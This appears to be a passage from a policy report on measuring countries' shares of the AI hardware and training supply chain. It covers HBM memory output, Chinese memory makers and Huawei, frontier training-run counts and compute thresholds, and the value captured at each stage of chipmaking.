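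Only estimates are available for the third quarter. The investment bank Bernstein puts Samsung's HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. That would put Samsung ahead for the first time in the current boom, but the comparison is uncertain because Bernstein and Counterpoint seem to differ on the second quarter. Bernstein's growth rates of 33% for Samsung and 11% for SK hynix imply that the two were almost level that quarter, while Counterpoint put Samsung's revenue at only two-thirds of SK hynix's. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares would leave SK hynix about 25% ahead in the third quarter.

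This disagreement affects the national share much less. Combining Counterpoint's shares with Bernstein's growth rates puts South Korea's share between 80% and 85%, assuming Micron's HBM revenue grew by 0% to 40% in the quarter.

### Where Micron makes its HBM

Counting HBM output by where it is produced changes little for South Korea. Bernstein bases its estimates on exports from the Korean provinces where Samsung and SK hynix produce HBM, and both companies are adding HBM capacity in South Korea, in Pyeongtaek and Cheongju.

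It changes a lot for the United States. Micron's *corporate profile* lists factories in the United States, Japan, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, India and China, but does not show which ones make HBM. The American factories can be ruled out for now. In May, Micron (2026) began making a generation of DRAM called 1-alpha in Manassas, Virginia, and described it as the most advanced memory ever produced in the United States. HBM3E uses a newer generation, so its dies must be made in another country.

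Micron's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) likely comes from Japan and Taiwan. *Micron breaks ground on Hiroshima expansion to boost AI memory chip production* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the 1.5 trillion yen expansion of Micron's Hiroshima plant is mainly to make more HBM. Micron presumably stacks the chips in Taiwan, because its new HBM packaging plant in Singapore won't start production until early 2027.

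| Country | By headquarters | By location |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About 82% | About 82% |
| United States | About 18% | Close to 0% |
| Japan and Taiwan | 0% | About 18% |

The US government could order Micron not to sell HBM to outsiders, so the 18% is a reasonable figure for a denial test. For a self-sufficiency test, the American share should be zero, because the US government can't keep a factory in Hiroshima or Taiwan running without the host's cooperation.

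New factories will complicate the location count. *마이크론, HBM4 증설 속 대만 신공장 차질…삼성·SK 추격 변수* (권, 2026) reports that Micron aims to produce the first wafers at a new DRAM fab in Idaho in mid-2027. If Micron sent dies from Idaho to Singapore for stacking, the HBM would count as American under a rule based on where dies are made, but Singaporean under one based on where they are stacked. SK hynix's planned packaging plant in Indiana raises the same question, since its dies would probably come from South Korea. Voltgrid News' *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (2026) reports that the Indiana plant is now a year late.

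Micron aims to eventually make 40% of its DRAM in the United States (Chen, 2026, *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*). If it did the same with HBM and kept its current market share, the United States would make about 7% of the world's HBM. Micron has effectively stopped building a new fab in Taoyuan, Taiwan, because of a labour dispute, but it says its existing Taiwanese plants are running normally.

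### Revenue and bits

Newer generations of HBM generally cost more per gigabyte, so a company that switches early gains revenue share without making more memory. For example, if HBM4 costs 50% more per gigabyte than HBM3E, a country that ships 40 gigabytes of HBM4 while the rest of the world ships 60 gigabytes of HBM3E has 40% of the bits but half the revenue.

Something like this may explain part of Samsung's jump in the second quarter, when it was expanding its HBM4 sales. In September, its HBM exports were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK hynix's. Bernstein takes this as a sign of Samsung's strength in HBM4, though it doesn't mean Samsung's prices were four times as high. The Swiss bank UBS expects Samsung to have a 41% share in bits in 2027 and SK hynix 39%. That would give South Korea 80%, close to its current share of revenue.

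Shares of the whole DRAM market are a worse guide to HBM output. SK hynix's share of DRAM revenue fell from 39% to 25% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, partly because it concentrates on HBM while ordinary memory prices were rising much faster, as 钛媒体's *机构：美光DRAM市场份额紧追SK海力士，位列第三* explains. In the third quarter, HBM revenue nearly doubled from a year earlier but shrank as a share of DRAM revenue, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

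A coalition that wants to know how many AI chips countries outside it could equip should measure high-bandwidth memory output in bits and check which generations of memory those bits belong to. Revenue data is much easier to find, and is acceptable as long as the same few countries make every generation.

### China's position

CXMT had 10% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 9% in the third, up from 4% and 5% a year earlier. It is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, but it doesn't appear in Counterpoint's HBM table. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

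CXMT is trying to change that. It has sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers, and one of Reuters' sources said in late October that limited production would begin within two months. In testing, the memory performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3.

Huawei also advertises its own HBM but hasn't named the manufacturer, and some of it may not be HBM. Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, argues that the memory in the 950PR chip is probably closer to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower. The chip has half the memory bandwidth of Huawei's previous model, and in a purported photograph the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM.

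China's share of HBM output depends on whether the memory in the 950PR counts as Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026 and to use 52% of the world's HBM. If each chip carries 288 gigabytes, as Rubin does, world output is about 3.3 billion gigabytes. Epoch AI's estimates for CXMT and the smaller Chinese company XMC imply about 30 million gigabytes, or roughly 1% of world output. Including the 950PR's memory would add 3 percentage points.

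Even 1% may be too high, because CXMT's HBM3E is arriving so late. But the share should grow. Epoch AI's assumptions for 2028 imply that Chinese companies will make around 6% of the world's HBM.

### How much memory limits Huawei

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia sells. Because they are much weaker, they add up to only 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. That is less than 4%. Most of the chips depend on something other than Chinese HBM:

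| Chip | Number in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory similar to LPDDR |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile, freed up partly by smuggling in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The stockpile equals only about three weeks of the world's 2026 HBM output, and Epoch AI expects it to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 could be about 1% of Nvidia's.

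The drop from 4% to 1% reflects the expected loss of the foreign memory that supports most of Huawei's HBM chips today, not a decline in China's memory industry. Using Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output in 2026 would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's, so its domestically supplied share is set to double to 1% by 2028.

Epoch AI's model assumes that memory is what limits Huawei, so these forecasts can't prove it. The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence. They buy HBM through unofficial channels at up to several times the normal price, according to Reuters, and CXMT is starting production even though it will have to discard or rework most of what it makes. Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised their chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs have climbed.

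An HBM embargo would still leave gaps. The 950PR provides over 40% of the computing power Huawei is expected to add in 2026, apparently without using any HBM, so CXMT's strength in ordinary memory partly offsets its weakness in HBM. Smuggling could also help Huawei, but only to a limited extent. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers provided in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

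By 2028, memory will explain less of the gap between Nvidia and Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. A coalition that tracked only HBM would see China's share rise to around 6% and could easily overestimate China's AI compute production.

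Epoch AI also tried an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China's memory fabs start 2 million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

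## Counts of frontier training runs

Besides counting inputs to AI such as chips, wafers, machines and memory, a coalition can count how many of the world's largest training runs its members' companies have carried out. The result depends heavily on the size cutoff. American developers released about half of the notable AI models of 2025, but they carried out all the known training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

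### Estimating the size of a run

Few frontier developers publish how much computation they use, so analysts have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its model database, prefers to work from the model's design. For a standard language model, the formula is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and parts of words in its training data. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

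Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose latest version dates from July 2025, is an example. It has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, so only those 22 billion belong in the formula. With about 36 trillion training tokens, the run works out to 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. That is 48 times the 10²³ threshold and about half the 10²⁵ threshold. An analyst who used all 235 billion parameters would get 5 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the run above the higher threshold. The run counts as Chinese because Alibaba is a Chinese company.

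If a developer keeps the design secret, analysts may still know something about the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but chips in a large run typically reach only 30% to 50% of their peak speed, a fraction called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100s would need about 72 days for a run of that size. At 30% or 50%, they would do about 3.7 × 10²⁶ or 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

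When the hardware is secret too, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Epoch AI reports that when it tried this method on such models, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the 10²⁵ threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴.

Epoch AI labels its estimates of training compute "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that they should be right to within a factor of about 3, 10 or 30 respectively. Its estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run, is speculative, so the run could have used several times more or less compute than estimated.

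### Which state gets the credit

Most counts assign a run to the developer's home state, but they differ on joint projects. Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where at least one author's institution is based, so the same model can count two or three times. Our World in Data also lets one model count for several countries. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* divides each multinational model's compute equally among the countries involved.

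Google DeepMind is the hardest frontier developer to assign to a country, because it has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. One table from Epoch AI lists its Gemini 3 models under both the United Kingdom and the United States, while a table from August 2026 lists them under the United States alone. Google DeepMind developed 6 of the 33 models that Epoch AI had identified above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. The United Kingdom ranks second in the world, ahead of China with four, if it gets full credit for those six models, but has none if they are credited only to the United States.

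Both governments can regulate the company, so a coalition that includes either has some claim to those runs. It should still count each run only once when calculating coverage.

### How the list shrinks

| Cutoff | Period | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | Released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom 1 each |
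| At least 10²⁵ FLOP | Up to mid-2025 | 26 | 4 | France 2; Saudi Arabia 1 |
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP, where estimates exist | Up to August 2026 | 3 (GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4) | 0 | None |

The table counts Google DeepMind's models above 10²⁵ FLOP under the United States. The three models in the last row came from the three largest known training runs of 2025, so counting that year's largest runs would give the same result.

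Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models from 2025, about 53% of them American and 32% Chinese. Epoch AI, which compiles the list, includes models that set a new record on a recognised test, collect more than 1,000 citations, or have over a million monthly users, among other criteria. A small model can qualify, so the count is a better measure of the breadth of a country's AI research than of its largest training runs.

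The count also depends on a few companies. LG AI Research developed four of the South Korean models, so the country could nearly drop out of the count if that company stopped publishing. South Korea is indispensable for memory chips, but it has no model on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

France and Saudi Arabia are on that list, but only just. Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that Aramco's Metabrain and the first version of Mistral Large each took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Raising the cutoff to 2 × 10²⁵ would remove Saudi Arabia, leave France with one model and cut China's count from four to two.

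Epoch AI thinks another 22 models fall below 10²⁵ but can't confidently rule out that they exceed it. In the extreme case that all 22 exceeded it and none were American, the American share would drop from 79% to 47%.

### Counting runs or counting compute

A plain count treats Grok 3 and Metabrain as equals, although Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3 used about 40 times as much compute. An alternative is to add up the compute of each country's runs. Of the 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, 25 have a numerical estimate:

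| State | Share of the 25 runs | Share of their compute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 90% |
| China | 16% | 7% |
| France | 8% | 3% |
| Saudi Arabia | 4% | 1% |

Grok 3 alone makes up over a third of the compute. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for GPT-4.5 sixfold, from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.8 × 10²⁶, and lowered Grok 3's from 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶. Both models are American, so errors in their sizes have little effect on the split between countries. With the new figures, the American share would be about 91%.

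Poleg weights each notable model that has a compute estimate by that estimate and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute. Weighting suits a coalition that wants to know how much large-scale training it covers. A plain count is more useful for planning supervision, since an inspector has to deal with every developer separately.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

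A fixed threshold gradually falls behind the frontier. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". GPT-4, which led the field in March 2023, used about twice that threshold, while Grok 4 used about 50 times the threshold.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that over 200 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 if past trends continue, with 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. If a coalition kept the threshold at 10²⁶, its coverage would therefore fall as ordinary developers in more countries trained models above it, even if the coalition's members still did all the largest runs.

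A relative threshold avoids this. One option is to count only runs that use more than 10% of the largest run's compute. Epoch AI's central projection is 11 such models in 2030, so the list would stay manageable.

A single new run can change which models a relative count includes. At the end of 2024, the largest run with a compute estimate was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so models above a tenth of that, 5 × 10²⁴, qualified. These included French, Saudi and Chinese models. In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, then estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which raised the cutoff to 4.6 × 10²⁵. All the French, Saudi and Chinese models fell below it.

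Epoch AI now calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top 10 by training compute when it came out, but an earlier Epoch AI page used the top five. Widening the definition could add countries to the list of those with frontier models, even if no one trains a new model.

For a coalition that wants to restrict dangerous training, a fixed threshold has one advantage over a relative one: a run that was large enough to be dangerous in 2025 doesn't become safe because someone does a larger one in 2026. The coalition could use a fixed threshold for its rules and a relative one to identify who is at the frontier.

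### Undisclosed runs

Both kinds of threshold depend on compute estimates, which are getting harder to make. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models has been limited since early 2025.

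Epoch AI's August 2026 table has no compute figures for American models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It has them for several Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights and more of the technical details. The largest 2026 runs with an estimate are all Chinese: DeepSeek-V4-Pro (9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP), Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro (6.8 × 10²⁴) and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴). A count of this year's largest known runs would therefore give China a misleading 100% share.

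The most obvious gaps in the training-run data are American, unlike those in the chip data, so published figures probably understate the coverage of any coalition that includes the United States. Epoch AI's database can't include unannounced models, so a secret Chinese run would have the opposite effect.

The size of today's largest run is also unclear. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If this growth had continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run today would be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Grok 4 would barely pass a 10% threshold.

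Growth may have slowed, though. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixth of its estimate for the older GPT-4.5. Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies have been spending heavily on experiments to find more efficient training methods. A count of finished models doesn't include that spending.

Estimates of developers' total compute can partly fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A tenth of that, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, could do about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI could therefore have matched Grok 4 several times over without publishing anything that revealed it. The five developers for which Epoch AI makes such estimates are all American or American-owned, so the data don't yet allow a comparison with Chinese developers.

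### Where a run begins and ends

The idea of a single training run fits older models best. Developers now follow the initial training with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. This can add a lot of capability with little extra compute.

A country could make a big advance without its count of frontier training runs going up. For example, DeepSeek built R1 by further training its earlier model V3, and Epoch AI's projections treat the two as one model. Epoch AI's figures imply that the further training increased total training compute by about 6%, from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. R1 scored 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, up from V3's 133. GPT-4.5 scored 138 with over 100 times as much training compute as R1.

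Developers can also use compute to prepare training data. They may use an existing model to write synthetic data, or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. A copy of Epoch AI's database hosted by DataHub has separate fields for compute used on post-training and on generating such data, but filling them in depends on developers disclosing the information.

Distillation also makes it harder to assign a model to one country. DeepSeek has released a version of Meta's Llama that it trained on answers from its own R1 model. Epoch AI lists this version as Chinese, though Meta, an American company, did the original training.

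Reasoning models do extra computation each time they answer a question, and training totals don't include it. A count of training runs could therefore understate what a country with modest training runs but plenty of chips for inference can get out of its models.

Capable models can fall below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 150 on Epoch AI's index and Grok 4 scores 147, with overlapping margins of error, although V4-Pro used about a fiftieth of the training compute. V4-Pro's estimated compute is 3% below the threshold, but that estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. A coalition worried about what models can do should therefore look at test results as well as training compute.

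### Ordered in one country, run in another

Counting training runs by developer shows who ordered each run, but the chips may be in another country. For example, the models that Alibaba and ByteDance trained in Southeast Asia count toward China if runs are assigned by developer, but toward the host countries if they are assigned by location.

DataHub's copy of Epoch AI's database has fields for the data centre and cloud provider used for each run, so an analyst could count runs by location, rather than by the developer's country, wherever those fields are filled in. This would often make no difference for the leading American developers. For example, two of the main sites that Anthropic uses, Amazon's in Indiana and xAI's in Memphis, are in the United States. It would matter more for Chinese developers that train abroad.

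### Why runs are still worth counting

Despite these problems, this is the only one of the six measures that counts AI development directly. Installed chips are a poor substitute because most of them are used for something other than AI development. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, even including what they used to serve customers. A country can also host many chips without having a company that trains frontier models.

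Counting runs also shows which companies a coalition would have to regulate. OpenAI and xAI are the known developers of runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind are obvious candidates. The US government could regulate all four. No developer outside US jurisdiction is known to have done a run of this size, but that doesn't show that none could.

The measure's worst weakness is the lack of disclosure, which governments can also fix more easily than outside researchers can. A coalition could require its developers to report confidentially the compute, location and purpose of every large run, including runs for reinforcement learning and for generating training data. It would then have good figures for its own members but would still have to estimate everyone else's.

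## Value captured at each stage of the chip chain

Value added is the only one of the six measures that includes chip design. American companies have by far the largest share of value added because most of the money from an AI chip goes to its designer. European equipment makers, including the only supplier of EUV machines, get about 2% of the value created in the chip industry.

### Value added, revenue and exports

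Value added is a company's sales minus the cost of its inputs. *Translation to Impact* (2026), a US government report on science and technology from the National Science Board, includes energy, materials and purchased services among these inputs. The remainder covers wages, profits, taxes and the cost of machines.

Revenue is much easier to find, but adding up revenue along a supply chain counts the same inputs repeatedly. Here is an invented chain that ends with a $130 server:

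| Company | Revenue | Inputs bought | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese chemical maker | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| Taiwanese foundry | $20 | $5 | $15 |
| South Korean memory maker | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| American chip designer | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| Taiwanese server maker | $130 | $100 | $30 |
| **Total** | **$275** | **$145** | **$130** |

Value added sums to the price of the server, while revenue sums to more than twice that. The revenue total counts the $5 of chemicals four times: once when they are sold, and again in the prices of the foundry's wafer, the designer's chip and the finished server. This repeated counting also changes the ranking, because Taiwan leads the United States by 55% to 36% in revenue, but the United States leads by 46% to 35% in value added.

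The same double counting happens with real companies. Nvidia's revenue in 2025 was $205.7 billion and TSMC's was $122.5 billion, according to *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a survey of Taiwan's chip industry. If a fifth of TSMC's revenue came from Nvidia, adding the two together would count about $25 billion twice.

Gross profit is closer to value added, but for a chip factory it is usually smaller, because it also subtracts factory wages and the wear on machines. Export value overstates value added, because it includes everything the country imported to make its exports. Hillrichs and Wölfl find that Taiwan, China and South Korea have dominated exports of finished chips since the early 2010s, but an American-designed chip with South Korean memory can count in full as a Taiwanese export.

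### Shares by stage

Varadarajan and colleagues, writing for the Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), divide the whole industry's 2022 value added by stage and region. *Taiwan at the Core*, published in June 2026, still uses their figures, so there is probably no newer edition. Figures in the table are percentages, and a dash means less than 1%.

| Stage | Share of all value | US | EU | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan | China |
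|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software and core IP | 3 | 68 | 25 | – | – | 3 | – |
| Logic design | 30 | 65 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| Memory design | 9 | 25 | – | 7 | 60 | 4 | 3 |
| Design of other chips | 17 | 41 | 17 | 18 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Equipment | 12 | 47 | 18 | 26 | 3 | – | 3 |
| Materials | 5 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 28 | 18 |
| Wafer fabrication | 19 | 10 | 8 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 24 |
| Packaging and testing | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 28 | 30 |
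| **Whole chain** | **100** | **38** | **11** | **12** | **12** | **11** | **11** |

Core IP means ready-made circuit blocks that chip designers license instead of designing their own. Design accounts for more than half of all value in the chip chain and about three-quarters of the American total. Without design, the United States would look like one of several medium-sized participants with a strong equipment industry.

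In the table, Varadarajan and colleagues assign design, equipment and materials by company headquarters, but fabrication and packaging by factory location. They divide fabrication by capacity rather than by the value of the wafers. A wafer of Nvidia processors sells for far more than one of simple power chips, so Taiwan's 18% is probably too low and China's 24% too high. TSMC alone took 70% of the world's foundry revenue in 2025.

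The figures also predate the AI boom. American companies had 92% of the revenue of the ten largest chip designers in 2025, based on TrendForce's figures, and Nvidia alone had 57%. But a top-ten list overstates the leading country's share of the industry because it leaves out smaller companies. Across all design companies in 2024, the American share was about 69%, Taiwan's 17% and China's 12%.

The US share of design software and core IP was 74% in the 2021 edition of the same study and 68% in the later one. It isn't clear how much of that drop is real. In any case, the stage is tiny. Revenue from design software, core IP and related services was $5.75 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to ESD Alliance's *EDMD Q1 2026 Newsletter* (2026). That is about $23 billion a year, or 1.5% of the $1.5 trillion in chip sales that the industry expects for 2026.

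More recent figures from the National Science Board show that China produced 30% of the world's value added in semiconductor manufacturing in 2024, Taiwan 22%, the United States 19% and South Korea 11%. In 2002 and 2003, the United States and Japan together produced more than half.

These shares differ greatly from the 38% that Varadarajan and colleagues give the United States, mostly because they measure something else. The National Science Board counts manufacturing in the country where it happens, which presumably leaves out much of the income of companies like Nvidia that own no factories. Its category also includes circuit boards and other electronic components, which probably raises China's share. The 30% is therefore not a reliable estimate of China's share of chipmaking, let alone of AI chips.

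### American companies and American soil

The US share of the chip industry is around half when measured by company sales, but much less when measured by work done in the country. American companies made 50.4% of the world's chip sales in 2024 (SIA 2025). In 2025 they sold $425 billion of $795.6 billion, or 53.4%, their highest share since 1984 (LaRocca 2026, *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*). The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security estimated activity inside the country in its *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023).

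| Activity | Share of American companies | Share inside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | – | 47% |
| Design | 51% (2022) | 27% |
| Fabrication | – | 12% |
| Packaging and testing | 15% (2024, ten largest contractors) | Under 2% |
| Chip sales | 50.4% (2024) | – |

If American companies do 51% of the world's chip design and 27% of the world's chip design happens in the United States, American companies must do at least 24 percentage points of their share in other countries. This figure is approximate because the two estimates use different methods, but it fits the Bureau of Industry and Security's finding that American chip companies have about half their facilities abroad. The US government can regulate what these companies do abroad, but it can't stop their foreign engineers from joining local competitors.

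Sales shares also count a lot of foreign work as American. South Korea, the EU and Japan had 38.5% of sales in 2024, which leaves 11.1% for Taiwan, China and everyone else. TSMC's revenue that year was $90 billion, more than 11.1% of even the larger 2025 market, so SIA's figures can't include it. Leaving it out avoids counting TSMC's wafers twice, but the full price of an Nvidia chip then counts as American, including the part Nvidia paid to TSMC.

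American designers that don't sell their chips create the opposite error. Google uses most of its TPUs itself, so chip sales include what Broadcom charges Google but not the value of Google's own design work.

### Dividing up the price of an accelerator

An AI accelerator is a more relevant example than the average chip. Nvidia and its suppliers don't publish what each part costs, but industry totals give a rough idea for 2026.

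**Memory.** Bernstein's estimates for Samsung and SK hynix imply world HBM revenue of about $20 billion in the third quarter. Nvidia uses about 52% of the world's HBM. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, spread evenly over the year, implies Nvidia sales of about 1.5 million chips a quarter, or about $7,000 of memory per chip.

**Fabrication and packaging.** TSMC's revenue was $40.2 billion in the second quarter. If a fifth of that came from Nvidia, TSMC earned about $5,500 per Nvidia accelerator. This estimate is probably too high because it includes revenue from Nvidia's ordinary processors and networking chips. It is hard to say how much of the amount pays for packaging, but TSMC does nearly all of the fabrication and packaging in Taiwan, so the split hardly affects the national shares.

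**The designer's margin.** Nvidia keeps the rest of the chip's price, apart from the cost of smaller parts such as the substrate. Epoch AI says AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The table uses an assumed price of $40,000 and assigns each part of it to the country where the company receiving it is headquartered.

| Part | Amount | Share of price | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | $7,000 | 18% | South Korea ($5,700) and United States ($1,300) |
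| Fabrication and packaging | $5,500 | 14% | Taiwan |
| Nvidia's margin | $27,500 | 69% | United States |

The United States gets 72% of the price, and South Korea and Taiwan get about 14% each. These shares depend heavily on the price. At $25,000, about what an H100 cost, the American share would fall to 55%, still more than twice South Korea's. Counting memory by where it is made would move Micron's $1,300 to Japan and Taiwan, which would make little difference.

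The Netherlands isn't in the table because Nvidia doesn't buy from ASML. TSMC and the memory makers do, and they pay for the machines out of their $12,500. If they passed a tenth of that on to ASML, it would receive about 3% of the accelerator's price. The share is similarly small across the industry, where equipment makers in the whole EU had 18% of a stage that produced 12% of the value, or about 2% of the total.

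LaRocca says that chips make up more than 95% of the value of an AI server rack, which leaves under 5% for the other parts and the companies that assemble the rack.

### Who would need compensating

Value added shows which countries earn wages, profits and taxes from the chip trade, and therefore which have most to lose from restrictions on it. A coalition could use value added to work out how to share the costs, but it would need the value of the sales it would forbid, which can be distributed very differently from the total.

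Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, a report for the think tank ITIF, models what would happen if the United States and China stopped trading chips altogether. American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Their competitors would pick up most of it:

| Companies from | Change in first-year sales |
|---|---|
| United States | −$77 billion |
| South Korea | +$21 billion |
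| European Union | +$15 billion |
| Taiwan | +$14 billion |
| Japan | +$12 billion |
| China | +$9 billion |

These gains depend on the model's assumption that the United States doesn't use its foreign direct product rule to restrict foreign companies. If South Korea, the EU, Taiwan and Japan joined the ban, they would give up $62 billion of new sales as well as their existing sales to China. So allies would have a reason to ask for compensation, even though the United States starts with the largest share of the industry.

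Long wants the US government to minimize export controls, and the dollar amounts shouldn't be taken too literally. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) bases its market shares on the study by Varadarajan and colleagues, which predates most of Nvidia's growth. It also covers every kind of chip, so a ban on AI accelerators alone would affect countries in different proportions.

### Who can be replaced

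Value added is much less useful for identifying which countries a coalition needs, because a cheap input can be impossible to replace. The last column below shows each region's share of a stage multiplied by that stage's share of total value in 2022.

| Region and stage | What it supplies | Share of all value |
|---|---|---|
| United States, logic design | Most of the leading AI chip designs | 20% |
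| Taiwan, fabrication | About 90% of the most advanced logic chips | 3% |
| EU, equipment | All EUV machines | 2% |
| United States, design software and core IP | Most of the software that chip designers use | 2% |
| Japan, materials | Nearly all EUV photoresist | 0.6% |

Japan has the smallest share in this table, but *Taiwan at the Core* says Japanese companies have a near-monopoly on the photoresist that EUV machines need. A coalition that chose its members by value would recruit Japan for its equipment and chip designs and might overlook its photoresist.

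China has leverage of this kind too. It provides just over 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, but it has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (2026). When the Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed companies in the United States, they were most worried about domestic supplies of bare wafers, gases such as helium and neon, and liquid chemicals. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) concludes that self-sufficiency isn't realistic for the American chip industry, but argues that stockpiles and pre-approved suppliers could greatly reduce China's leverage.

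A country's share of value can also change with prices, even when production doesn't. World DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, far more than memory makers could have increased their output. South Korea's share of the industry's value must have jumped, but a coalition needed South Korean memory just as much before. Similarly, if Google and AMD forced Nvidia to halve its prices, the American share would fall without anyone outside the United States getting better at designing chips.

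Even the value of the entire chip market greatly understates what depends on it. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. That is more than 13 times the value of all chips sold in 2025. Lost chips would cause only part of the damage, but chip users stand to lose much more than sellers earn.

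### Measuring dependence with input-output tables

To estimate what users would lose, economists can use input-output tables, which record how much each industry in each country buys from every other. Suppose a carmaker spends 1% of its revenue on chips and 10% on electronic modules, and the module maker spends 20% of its revenue on chips. Including the chips in its modules, the carmaker spends 1% + (10% × 20%) = 3% of its revenue on chips, three times its direct spending.

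Real supply chains have many more steps. If A is a matrix that holds each industry's purchases per dollar of output, then A × A gives the purchases of its suppliers, A × A × A those of their suppliers, and so on. The sum of all the rounds has a simple form:

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. The same calculation can trace value added to the country that created it, so it can also avoid double counting.

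*Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) uses this kind of data to show that American industry depends on foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones, much more than ordinary trade statistics suggest. Standard tables combine chips with computers and other electronics. The OECD paper *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* uses new tables that list chips separately, so it can map which industries and countries rely on whose chips.

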